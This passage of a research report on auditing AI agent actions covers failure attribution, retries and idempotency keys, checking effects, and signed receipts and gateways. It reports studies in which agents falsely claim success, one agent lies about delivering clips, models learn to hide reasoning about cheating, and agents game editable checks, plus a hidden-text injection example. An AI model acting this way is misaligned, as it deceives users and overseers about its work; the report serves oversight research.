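But Ezell and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. They also cite evidence that developers can make stated reasoning less reliable by penalising models for reasoning about cheating, because the models may learn to hide such behaviour. So if the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the memo, the memo may still have influenced the action.

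Stated reasoning is most useful for choosing what to test. If it mentions the memo, the auditor can rerun the decision without the memo. An explanation the agent gives later, when alvarez asks why it sent the price list, is even weaker evidence. The model may no longer have the original input, and may simply offer a plausible reason.

### The information each explanation needs

The memo is only one possible explanation for the wrong attachment. Ezell and colleagues distinguish causes in the system's design, causes in the context of a particular run, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They then list the information needed to test for each. Applied to the price list, their list looks roughly like this:

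| Possible explanation | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Hidden text redirected the agent | The retrieved content, exactly as the model received it |
| Alvarez's request was ambiguous | The user's prompts |
| The harness passed on the wrong file | Logs of the harness's components |
| The mail tool had a fault | The tool's version, its state before and after, and any errors |
| A recent update changed the agent's behaviour | The system prompt, the exact model version and the change logs |
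| The agent overlooked the contract | The model's inputs, reasoning and actions |

A rerun also requires the sampling settings and access to the same model and harness. Much of this information is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping complete ones for investigators. They report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If the lawyer mentions the price list two months later, the text the model received may no longer exist unless the firm kept its own copy.

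### Automated failure attribution

Reading a long log by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to get language models to find the step where a run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark for this purpose. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. They define a *decisive error* by a counterfactual. If τ is the failed run and τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the run that results from correcting agent i's action at step t, the error is decisive when

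Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0,

where Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

However, the three expert annotators judged which correction would have helped by reading the logs, for a total of 84 hours, without rerunning anything. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best automated methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

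Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used reruns to label the step that caused a run to fail. Their software went through each failed run, replaced each action in turn with a corrected one, and reran the remaining steps, stopping when the task succeeded. It also planted errors in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. The researchers trained a small model on more than 2,000 of these examples. Because the software tries each step only once and stops at the first success, a rerun that succeeds by chance could lead it to label a harmless early step as the cause.

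*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much attribution depends on what the log records. Who&When stores what each agent wrote but not what it received, and the paper estimates that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. In the paper's own set of 220 failures, a model that could search the full records found the right step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when it had neither the agents' inputs nor the description of the system. Allowing it to rerun parts of the system raised the rate to 33%, so the fuller records helped much more than the reruns did.

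| Test | Material | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original methods (2025) | 184 failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgenTracer on Who&When (2025) | Short logs / long logs | 63.7% / 63.8% | 37.3% / 20.7% |
| AgentTrace (March 2026) | 550 synthetic failures of 8–15 steps | not reported | 94.9% |
| Seeing the Whole Elephant (April 2026) | 220 failures, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
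| LongRCA Bench (August 2026) | 1,140 failures, 156 steps on average | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Recent large models on Who&When (October 2026) | Short logs / long logs | 66.7% / 82.1% | 52.4% / 39.3% |

Wang's 94.9% is the outlier, and it is weak evidence about real incidents. He generated the runs from templates and planted 60% of the errors in the second or third step. A version of his method that used only a step's position still got 87.3%. Wang argues that early planning errors also do the most damage in practice. That may be true, but an auditor can't assume it about a particular run.

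The last row comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and combines the best scores of five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The scores on long logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that only 28 cases were tested. Zheng and colleagues also found that the internal activity of smaller models contained information missing from their answers. One model named the right step in 12.7% of short logs, but a simple classifier trained on its internal activity found it in 47.6%.

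Attribution results depend heavily on how long the failed runs are and how the failures arose. Who&When Pro, a successor with 12,326 failures, has runs averaging 7.5 steps. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by planting one error in each successful run and keeping only the runs whose outcome changed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses long runs that failed without a planted error. The decisive step typically came 48 steps before the end. The best of six methods, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found that step in 24.1% of cases. It named the right agent in 51.1%, compared with 40.3% for always choosing the agent most often at fault in each type of task.

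People find this hard too. Two annotators who independently labelled the same run in LongRCA Bench chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. Part of the disagreement may arise because the question is ambiguous. If a second agent was supposed to check attachments but let the price list through, the decisive failure under Chen and colleagues' definition is the missed check, because the run was still recoverable until then, while under LongRCA Bench's definition it is the step that introduced the wrong file. Neither definition would identify the supplier, because both assign responsibility only to parts of the agent system. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for this ambiguity with a benchmark of 289 failures that allows more than one attribution.

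Auditors can use automated attribution to decide which steps to look at first. If a model attributes a failure to step 14, somebody still has to correct that step and rerun the agent from there to test whether the correction would have prevented the failure.

### When only the text survives

Sometimes the log is missing altogether. Someone may have copied a report by several agents into an email, and nothing in the text shows which agent wrote what. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose *implicit execution tracing* for such cases. It hides a statistical signal in the text as the agents write it:

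1. Each agent has its own secret key.
2. Whenever its model chooses the next word or part of a word, the software slightly shifts the probabilities in a pattern that depends on the key.
3. An auditor with a registry of all the keys later measures how well each stretch of text fits each agent's pattern.
4. Where the best fit changes from one agent to another, the auditor marks a boundary.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the text to the right agent. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted for the purpose, achieved 74–84%, and language models that only read the text achieved at most about 32%. The signal did not significantly affect the agents' accuracy in two reasoning tests.

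The recovered names are less useful for identifying which agent caused a failure. Existing methods identified the responsible agent in 35–54% of cases when the Who&When logs included the original agent names, at most 4% when the names were removed, and 22–25% when the recovered names were used.

Implicit tracing works only if the agents' operators set it up in advance and cooperate. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the method's evaluation did not include attempts to remove or forge the signal. The method can recover the order in which agents' passages appear in the text, but not which agents exchanged messages. It also cannot show whether an action complied with a policy or whether someone altered a record.

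Implicit tracing also helps little with tool calls. *TRACE* (2026) points out that agent logs usually store structured actions rather than the words the model generated, so most of a signal in those words is lost. If the document agent and a search sub-agent wrote the email together, implicit tracing might show that the sub-agent wrote the second paragraph, but not which of them chose the price list. If an agent had copied the supplier's hidden instruction into the email, the passage would carry that agent's signal even though the idea came from the supplier.

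## What shows that an action had its effect

An auditor may know who authorised an action and what caused it without knowing whether it failed or happened twice. To find out, the auditor has to establish how far the action got. It is *requested* when the agent's side sends the request, *accepted* when the target system agrees to process it, and *executed* when the change takes place. Even then, the change may not last or achieve the principal's purpose.

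Payments show these steps more clearly than emails. Suppose the firm also runs an agent that handles refunds. A customer has paid £100, and the firm owes them £40 back.

| Step | In the refund | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The harness sends a request for £40 | The payment service's log of incoming requests | Whether the service will process it |
| Accepted | The service puts the refund in its queue | The service's reply, often a success code | Whether the payment goes through |
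| Executed | £40 goes to the customer's card | The service's refund ledger and the bank statement | Whether someone reverses it later |
| Still in place | The customer still has the £40 a month later | A new reading of the same records | Whether £40 was the right amount |
| Purpose achieved | The customer has what the firm owed them | The purchase terms and the customer's own answer | Sometimes a matter of judgement |

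A success code usually proves only that the service accepted the request. HTTP status code 202, for example, means that the server has accepted a request but may not have finished processing it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) points out that a server can return even 200, the general success code, for an operation it carried out only in part.

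A success message can even come from a system that cannot perform the action. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines MedAgentBench, a test environment that simulates hospital records. MedAgentBench tells agents that their write requests were "accepted and executed successfully", but it contains no code that changes a record. Its designers documented this simplification in their paper, but the agents are not told, and the benchmark's grader treats the message as evidence that the write happened.

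### One refund, two or none

Suppose the payment service accepts the request for £40, but its reply gets lost, and the harness records a timeout after 30 seconds. The agent tries again and this time receives the reply "accepted". Three outcomes are still possible:

| Refunds paid | Harness log | Payment service's ledger | Customer's account | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One timeout, one acceptance | One completed refund, one failed | +£40 | £60 |
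| Two | One timeout, one acceptance | Two completed refunds | +£80 | £20 |
| None | One timeout, one acceptance | Two failed refunds, for example because the card is closed | No change | £100 |

The harness log is the same in all three cases, so the auditor needs the service's ledger or the customer's account.

Counting the lines in a ledger can also give the wrong number of payments. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a merchant whose payment processor, ledger, order system and bank feed receive messages about the same payment late, twice or not at all. If a settlement message arrives twice, the ledger and the bank feed show two lines for one payment. The processor keeps a single status for each operation, so the duplicate doesn't appear there. An auditor who finds two £40 refunds in a ledger should therefore check whether they have different refund identifiers and whether £80 actually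 left the firm's account.

An *idempotency key* is a label that a client attaches to a request so that the service acts on it only once, even if the client sends it again. If both requests for £40 have the key R-77, the service pays at most one refund and returns the original result for the retry. The shared key also shows the auditor that the harness sent both requests for the same refund. Without it, the second request might be a retry or a separate refund.

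A key rules out a second refund only if the original request already had it, because a key added to the retry cannot protect an original without one. The service must also enforce keys, and the retry must arrive before the service deletes the key. In the test rules of *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), the service does this after 24 hours. The retry must also have the same content as the original. Li (2026) notes in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that the payment company Stripe rejects a repeated key with different parameters.

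The way the harness creates the key can also lead to too many or too few refunds. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's name, the type of action, its content and a time window. If a harness recomputed such a key for a retry in the next window, the key would change and the customer could get two refunds. If the firm owed the customer two separate refunds of £40 in one window, both would have the same key and the service would pay only one.

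Some services can prevent duplicates without a key. Li's test environment treats refunds as naturally idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. This makes sense for a full refund, since a shop would not return the same £100 twice, but a £40 partial refund on a £100 purchase could be issued twice because the total would still be less than the purchase price.

### Retrying while the original request may still be running

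After a timeout, a careful agent looks up the refund before trying again. If it finds nothing, the original request may have failed, may still be in progress, or may have succeeded without showing up yet. Liu and colleagues work out what each decision leads to. Applied to the refund, the number of payments would be:

| Agent's decision | Original failed | Original still in progress | Original done but not yet visible |
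|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They consider a retry justified only if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence shows that the original attempt has not taken effect and no longer can. A retry without either may turn out well, but only by luck. An auditor can therefore find that an agent handled a timeout badly even though the customer received exactly £40.

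Li proves that checking whether the refund went through cannot solve this problem by itself. Suppose that if the original request has failed, the agent always completes the refund within T seconds of the timeout, which means it must retry within that time. Suppose also that the original request is still in progress and takes effect δ seconds after the timeout, and that changes take λ seconds to become visible. If δ > T + λ, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen after a failure, so it retries and the customer gets two refunds. If the service guaranteed a maximum processing time, the agent could wait that long before checking, but few services publish one.

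Li also tested nine models on six simulated services in 25,930 runs, and graded each run against a ledger of the effects that had occurred. The six strongest models, when told to do everything exactly once, almost never duplicated an action if only the reply had been lost (0.5% of runs). They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the original request was still in progress, and in 74% when the network delivered a single request twice, which produces no error that could prompt a check. Waiting a minute or more before retrying a request that was still in progress did not help, because the agents could not know how long the original would take. All 123 runs in which an agent did this produced a duplicate.

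When Li let every action accept a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key for a request still in progress caused a duplicate. In a test with processing times of up to two hours, agents got 84% of runs right when software made them wait an hour before checking, and runs took an average of 50 minutes. With keys, agents got 92% right in under a minute.

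Agents do not always choose the right key, however. Liu and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key and an invalid one. It chose the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose the valid key. It seems safer for the harness to attach the keys, and the log should include them.

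Agents can also make the opposite mistake and leave the work undone. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models the same ambiguous reply whether or not an operation had taken effect. The agents reached their goal in 67 of 180 runs when the operation had taken effect, but in only 14 of 180 when it had not. In 235 of the 310 runs in which an agent received the reply, it neither successfully looked up the affected item nor successfully retried the operation. The agent still submitted its work in 214 of those 235 runs.

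### Checking before and after an action

The best check reads the result through a different path from the one that carried out the action. For the refund, that could mean reading the bank statement instead of the refund tool's reply. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from a team at Huawei, applies this idea to agents that operate desktop software. Its harness reads saved files back from the disk, because a file can differ from what the application displays. Two paths are separate only if their data comes from different places, because two screens that read the same outdated copy of a database will show the same wrong result.

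The check should also cover the content of the result. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues require that an invoice record exists and has the right number and amount, since a partial failure can leave an incomplete record. In 300 simulated runs on two tasks, they compared an agent that retried after every error with one whose software checked the result before each retry. At the highest error rate, duplicates fell with the check from 72% to 20% of runs on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other.

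A reading from before the action is also useful, because a £40 refund that the customer's account shows afterwards may have been there already. Comparing the two readings can also reveal side effects. Bellibatlu and colleagues test tools by saving the full state of a simulated system before and after a single call. They then check that every effect listed in the tool's description has occurred and, for some tools, that nothing else has changed. One car rental tool left the end time out of the booking but included it in its success message, so an agent that relied on the message would have missed the error.

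Two snapshots can still miss what happened between them. If the refund agent pays £40 twice and then charges the customer £40, the final balance is correct, but the customer has had an unexpected charge on their card. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) therefore recommends checking the history of effects as well as the final state. Li grades this way, counting a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it.

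#### Waiting until the effect is final

Some checks fail because they come too early. In one of Sharma's cases, a card payment begins at second 10 and settles at second 300. Until then, even a direct query to the authoritative record returns "unknown", because there is no outcome yet. The bank feed doesn't show the money until second 360, when the next batch of entries arrives.

Sharma compared nine programmed strategies for deciding whether to ship goods, using 321 tasks, each run under five patterns of message faults. A strategy that waited for a final answer before doing anything irreversible was right in 85.4% of runs, and it got the same tasks right under every pattern. One that repeatedly read the merchant's systems was right in 54.0% of runs but got only 17.4% of tasks right under all five patterns. Shipping at the first sign of payment was right in 65.7% of runs, but it lost more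 money than any other strategy on pairs of tasks that looked identical at the time of the decision and ended differently.

A final outcome may also change later. A cardholder can dispute a payment long after it settles, and Sharma treats the dispute as a new event that does not make the earlier decision wrong. An auditor's statement that a refund is in place therefore needs to include the date on which it was true.

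### Reads and shared effects

Reading data usually changes nothing, so a confidential contract looks the same after the document agent reads it. The best evidence is the file server's access log, which can show which file the server sent to which account and when. The log cannot show whether the model used the content. If the harness had saved a copy, the agent could also read the contract again without creating a new log entry.

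Writing can be hard to verify too. One of the social networks in Li's simulation offers no way to list existing posts. The strongest models caused duplicates less often when they could not look up the result (13% of the relevant runs) than when they could (28–31%). This is because they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened, when they had no way to check, but otherwise trusted a lookup that did not yet show the action's effect.

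When several people or agents can change the same record, its final state does not show who changed it. While the refund agent was waiting for a reply, a colleague might have paid the customer £40 by hand. If the agent's request then failed, the account would show the right amount, but the agent's claim to have paid it would be false. If the request succeeded, the customer would have £80 although the agent had sent only one refund. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs ledger entries that identify the account or program that made each payment.

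Graders of agents sometimes deliberately ignore whether the agent caused the result. *SCOUT* (2026) instructs an automated judge to pass a task if the final state is right, "regardless of how it got there or who did it". That is reasonable if the user only cares about the result, but a pass is not evidence that the agent produced it.

### Agents that wrongly report success

Duplicated and unfinished actions also lead to false reports. Li found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an effect. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that gave its final answer while the web page still showed a "pending" status.

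*RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots. Claude Code claimed that the task was complete in 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 70.9%. On a subset of tasks, a separate judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's from only the last images the agent had received, so the agents often had the evidence they needed. Telling an agent which of its actions had failed reduced the share of failed runs with a false claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%. A robot may carry out each movement correctly and still not achieve what the user wanted.

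How often agents wrongly report success also seems to depend on the kind of task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined 1,879 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, in which the agent had recorded whether it thought it had succeeded. The agent had recorded success in 75.8% of them. The rate was highest for tasks in a music app (94.5%), which mostly involve reading, and lowest for tasks in a shopping app (65.2%), where the agent has to place orders. These runs used older models such as GPT-4o, so these rates may be out of date.

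Asking another model to read the transcript is a poor remedy. The same paper tested five models as judges, with several prompts, on customer-service tasks from the benchmark tau2-bench. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple statistical classifier based on word patterns, set to flag a tenth of all runs, found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, so it is only useful for choosing which runs to check against the target system's records.

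### Grading by final state

Benchmarks often compare the final state of a simulated system with the expected one instead of relying on agents' reports. In an early example, tau-bench (2024), agents handle customer-service requests and a program compares the final database with the correct one. Bellibatlu and colleagues mention a later review that found tau-bench counted empty responses as successes. More recent audits have found that its successor, tau2-bench, and other benchmarks wrongly passed some attempts and wrongly failed others.

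In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 verdicts from four benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of them (18.5%). In one tau2-bench task, a user asked an agent to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything, and the check accepted this because it required the database to be unchanged. In another, the agent correctly gave $708 as the cost of a user's remaining flights. The check rejected the answer because it required "1628", a total that included flights the user was cancelling.

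Dong, Ma and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). The agent had succeeded in 16 of them, and the task was broken in 7. One task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

| Check under review | Verdicts reviewed | Wrong verdicts | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks (Vaghasiya and colleagues) | 496 | 92 | Both directions |
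| tau2-bench retail, one of the four | 112 | 11 | 8 right results rejected, 3 wrong ones accepted |
| Five computer-use benchmarks (Dong and colleagues) | 150, all recorded failures | 23 | 16 right results rejected, 7 broken tasks |
| Tool-Veritas, a new benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues | 420 | 19 | All right results rejected |

Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their figures cannot show how often a benchmark accepts a wrong result. Tool-Veritas seems to avoid accepting wrong results by using a program to check the facts first and a language model only for matters such as tone. But its developers ran the comparison themselves, on their own tasks.

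A correct final state does not show that the agent followed the rules. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* cites a study of tau-bench by Cao and colleagues, in which 27–78% of recorded successes involved a breach of procedure. No grant covered email tx-23, but it would still pass a check for delivery alone.

Grading with a language model instead of a program causes other problems. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on a benchmark graded by a model, and its score varied between 57.9% and 76.8%. Some of the variation came from the agent, but the grader also wrote new criteria for every run. *TeamBench* (2026) had three models grade 285 runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.74 when they could see the benchmark program's verdict and 0.07 when they could not. An auditor who wants a second opinion on a result should therefore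 not reveal the original verdict.

Comparing two different checks is another way to find errors. *MultiVerse* (2026) used one program that tests specific conditions and another that compares the database before and after. People reviewed the cases where the two disagreed, and tests that were too strict were corrected.

### When the check becomes the goal

Training an agent against a check reinforces any behavior that passes the check, even if the developers didn't want it. For example, if developers reward the refund agent whenever an order's status field reads "refunded", and the agent can edit that field, it can earn the reward without refunding the customer.

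A check that looks only at the final state can also reward an agent that was dishonest along the way. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips without permission and a tool rejected the attempt. One agent admitted this, while the other told the user that it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission and completed the task, so both received the full reward. Training with such a check gives an agent no incentive to report honestly.

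Part of the remedy is to use a data source that the agent cannot edit, such as the bank's records, and to hide the exact scoring rule from the agent. The Huawei team's harness, for example, runs on tasks whose scoring function the agent never sees. People can also adjust a check to suit the results, so it helps to choose the test, the data source and when to take the reading before anyone knows the outcome. For the refund, the firm might decide in advance that, after ten days, the bank's records must show exactly one £40 payment to the customer's card and no other transaction for that order.

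Zhu and colleagues recorded their choice of main measures before the formal runs of *AGIBenchmark* began and labelled later analyses as exploratory. They also rescored all 1,080 runs with a separately written program. It reproduced every verdict on whether an agent had reached its goal, but the comparison led them to change three verdicts on whether the agent had supported its report with evidence.

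A check fixed in advance can still be wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) used a grader that gave identical results every time but rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. A version that accepted more wordings changed the verdict on 46 answers from "wrong" to "right". It could not reject any answer the original had accepted, because it only added acceptable answers, and each addition might also let a wrong answer pass. If a firm finds such an error in its refund check, it should keep the original verdicts, record the correction and apply it to every refund, including those that had passed.

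## When the target system or a third party can verify an outcome

The bank's records are better evidence of a £40 refund than the refund agent's report because the bank is independent of the agent. Independence has several parts, and a verifier can have some of them and lack others:

- *Control*: the agent and the people who run it cannot alter the verifier's software or records.
- *Interest*: the verifier neither gains nor loses from what it finds.
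- *Data source*: the verifier's information does not come from the agent or its harness.
- *Method*: the verifier reaches its result in a different way, so it is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

| Verifier | Control | Interest | Data source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked to check its own work | No | No | No | No |
| An outside auditor who reads only the agent log | Yes | Mostly, but the operator may pay the auditor | No | Yes |
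| The firm's mail gateway, run by another team | Yes | No, because both teams work for the firm | Yes | Yes |
| The bank that paid the refund | Yes | Mostly, but the bank may be liable for its own errors | Yes | Yes |

How much a missing part matters depends on the dispute. If alvarez and the agent's team disagree about an email, the gateway's log should settle it, since neither side can edit the log. If a client accuses the firm of leaking a document, the client may reasonably want a record from outside the firm, such as the recipient's mail server record.

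Two methods of checking can be less independent than they seem. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, which checks each tool call with two separately written policy engines and refuses to decide if they disagree. But the engines share some helper code. When Shaw planted faults in the system, five in the shared code changed both engines in the same way, so comparing the engines didn't reveal them. Only a comparison with a result written down beforehand did.

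Two signatures do not prove that two independent parties signed. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) presents a prototype in which a log and a witness sign with different keys, but the same people administer both. Alshammari and Bahsi acknowledge that whoever deploys such a system has to ensure that the log and the witness are run independently.

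Public descriptions of agents rarely give enough detail to judge a checker's independence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 papers and other documents and found a clearly independent checker in only 4, and a partial description in 36. A checker counted as independent if it was separate from the acting component or used meaningfully different evidence. Asking the same model again was not enough by itself. One person classified the documents, and some systems may have checks that their developers have not described.

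### Five conditions for outside verification

Even a fully independent party can confirm an outcome only if it has the right information. For a disputed email, an auditor can look for five conditions:

1. *The effect passes through the verifier.* A mail gateway meets this condition if emails have no other way out. A timestamping authority does not, because it never observes the email.
2. *The verifier can tie the action to the agent or to a grant.* A gateway that records only an account shared with employees cannot do this.
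3. *The verifier records the effect-setting arguments.* For P-7, these are the recipient and the hash of the attachment.
4. *The verifier's record is complete for the period.* An outage on 12 March leaves a gap in a claim about the whole month.
5. *The auditor can obtain the record.* The recipient's mail server may have a perfect log that its owner refuses to share or has already deleted.

Some questions don't require all five. One authentic gateway entry can show that a message went to a certain address, even if the gateway lost the rest of that day's log. To show that the agent sent no other emails, the auditor needs a complete record and assurance that no route bypassed the gateway.

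A record can contain the right decision and still omit one of the request's arguments. In one of Shaw's tests, planted faults removed an argument from the request before the policy check. The decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and only comparing the recorded request with the original revealed the loss.

To judge whether the evidence is complete, an auditor has to know what the verifier could observe. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes that every record of an action state its "capture scope", and that reviewers mark missing or contradictory events as gaps. A gateway's scope might be "all email from the firm's domain", which would exclude a file the agent uploaded to a website.

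In Alshammari and Bahsi's design, the parties save a bundle of evidence for each message between agents, so that a reviewer can check it later without access to either party's live systems. The bundle contains the sender's signature, proof that a log included the message and, if the policy requires them, proof of delegated authority and a receipt signed by the recipient. The reviewer's software does not infer receipt from a successful transmission or a log entry. It rejected all 17 cases in the researchers' main set of defective cases, but the messages came from synthetic healthcare workflows, not from organisations in a real dispute.

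### Who signs the receipt

A receipt is a signed statement about one action, and its weight as evidence depends on what the signer observed and who controls the signing key. Figuera's *Notarized Agents* compares seven existing systems with Sello, the protocol it proposes. In the Agent Passport System, the agent that acts signs the receipt. In Agent Receipts, the platform that runs the agent signs it. Pipelock and AgentROA put the key in a gateway or similar software under the operator's control. Signet is the closest to Sello, because the server that provides a tool can sign its own responses. As of May 2026, Pipelock's developers also planned receipts from an independent witness but had not released them.

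| Signer | What the signer can observe | Who could issue a false receipt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own request and the reply | The operator, or anyone who takes over the agent |
| The runtime that carries out tool calls | The call and the tool's reply | The operator |
| The operator's gateway | The request that passes through it | The operator, but not the agent alone |
| The receiving service | The request that arrived and what the service did with it | The service |
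| An outside witness | Only what passes through the witness or what others submit | The witness |

The receiving service is usually in the best position to verify an outcome, because it receives the request and carries out the action. An outside witness may have less of a stake in the result but also less information, especially if it signs only a log's checkpoints.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the agent signs a receipt and a service that enforces the policy then countersigns it. The countersignature is good evidence of the policy decision, because the service took part in it. It is weaker evidence that, for example, an email arrived, because the service may not have observed the delivery.

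A receipt for a decision also does not show the result. *CATP* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions locally, signs a receipt that covers its decision at the time of enforcement but not later log entries. If CATP allowed an email and the connection then failed, the receipt would still be valid.

#### Receipts from the runtime

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses runtime receipts to catch false statements by a model. The procedure has four steps:

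1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime carries it out.
2. The runtime creates a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, selected facts such as an email's sender, and the time.
3. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier. In its answer, it labels each claim, for example as tool output or as an inference, and cites the receipt that supports it.
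4. Separate software compares the claims with the receipts.

If the agent reports three emails from a client and the receipt contains two, the software flags the claim. If the agent cites a search that never ran, there is no matching receipt.

Basu tested this on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in four languages, 1,200 with a planted falsehood and 600 without.

| Planted falsehood | Detected |
|---|---|
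| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found", although the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. The 91% seems slightly too high, because the six types are equally common and their rates average 87%. Both figures are well above the 68% for the best alternative, a classifier that judged the response without receipts. The check added about 12 milliseconds per response. Real falsehoods may be subtler than planted ones. The method also relies partly on the model to label its own claims, which models did as instructed in roughly 85–92% of cases.

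These receipts protect a user from a model's mistakes better than they protect an outsider from the operator. The runtime authenticates each receipt with an HMAC, a code computed from the data and a secret key. The same key creates and checks the HMAC, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. In Basu's printed format, the HMAC also doesn't cover the number of results or the selected facts, although the software compares the agent's claims with them. It does cover a hash of the tool's output, so a careful auditor would recompute the number and the facts from a saved copy of that output.

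A valid receipt can also contain a tool's error. Of the claims that Basu's software marked "fully verified", 98.7% were correct, and most of the errors occurred because the tool had returned wrong data.

In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), a local service beside the agent signs the receipts. In 85% of test episodes, the receipts were enough to reconstruct the full sequence of actions. Gupta argues that an agent cannot act undetected because every valid tool call passes through the service, but this holds only for the tools behind that service. The paper gives two rates of false alarms, under 7% in the text and 9% in a table.

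#### Records from a gateway

A gateway can check and record each tool call before it takes effect. *Aegis* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026; unrelated to the 2025 failure study of the same name) suggests that this need not slow an agent noticeably. A small library in the agent's program intercepts each tool call and sends its arguments to the gateway. The gateway checks for signs of an attack, applies the operator's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records every decision in a signed hash chain.

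In 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. The gateway ran locally, and one in another data centre would probably add more delay, but the delay could grow considerably and still be short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model often takes to reply. Aegis raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries whose "or" conditions resembled an attack. It also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but the researchers had assembled the set from known techniques.

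Nian and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Aegis, cite these figures as evidence that auditable checkpoints are practical. They note that the gateway records the full arguments, the output and the decision, but identifies only the immediate executor and the session. An auditor would still need other records to trace a call back through several agents to alvarez.

The contents of a record depend on where the operator puts the check. Shaw compared four positions for the check under the same policy and measured all delays on one laptop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

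| Position of the check | What the check can observe | Limit | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper inside the agent's program | Every argument and the tool's definition | No network destination | 39.5 ms |
| Hook in a coding agent | The tool name and input that the agent's software reports | Depends on that software's report | 43.9 ms |
| Proxy on the network path | The destination and the main fields of the request | No tool definition | 54.7 ms |
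| Gateway in front of an MCP server | The tool name and arguments | The caller's identity comes from the gateway's settings | 91.8 ms |

Shaw's delays are longer than those of Aegis, but the two systems do different work on different machines. Whether an agent can avoid the check matters more to an auditor than the delay. Aegis records arguments well, but it does not cover calls made outside its library, so it cannot show that no other calls were made. A network proxy records less about each tool, but the operator can block all traffic that does not go through it. Zhao advises operators to route consequential actions through a component that the agent does not control and to let that component write the second record.

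### How Sello works

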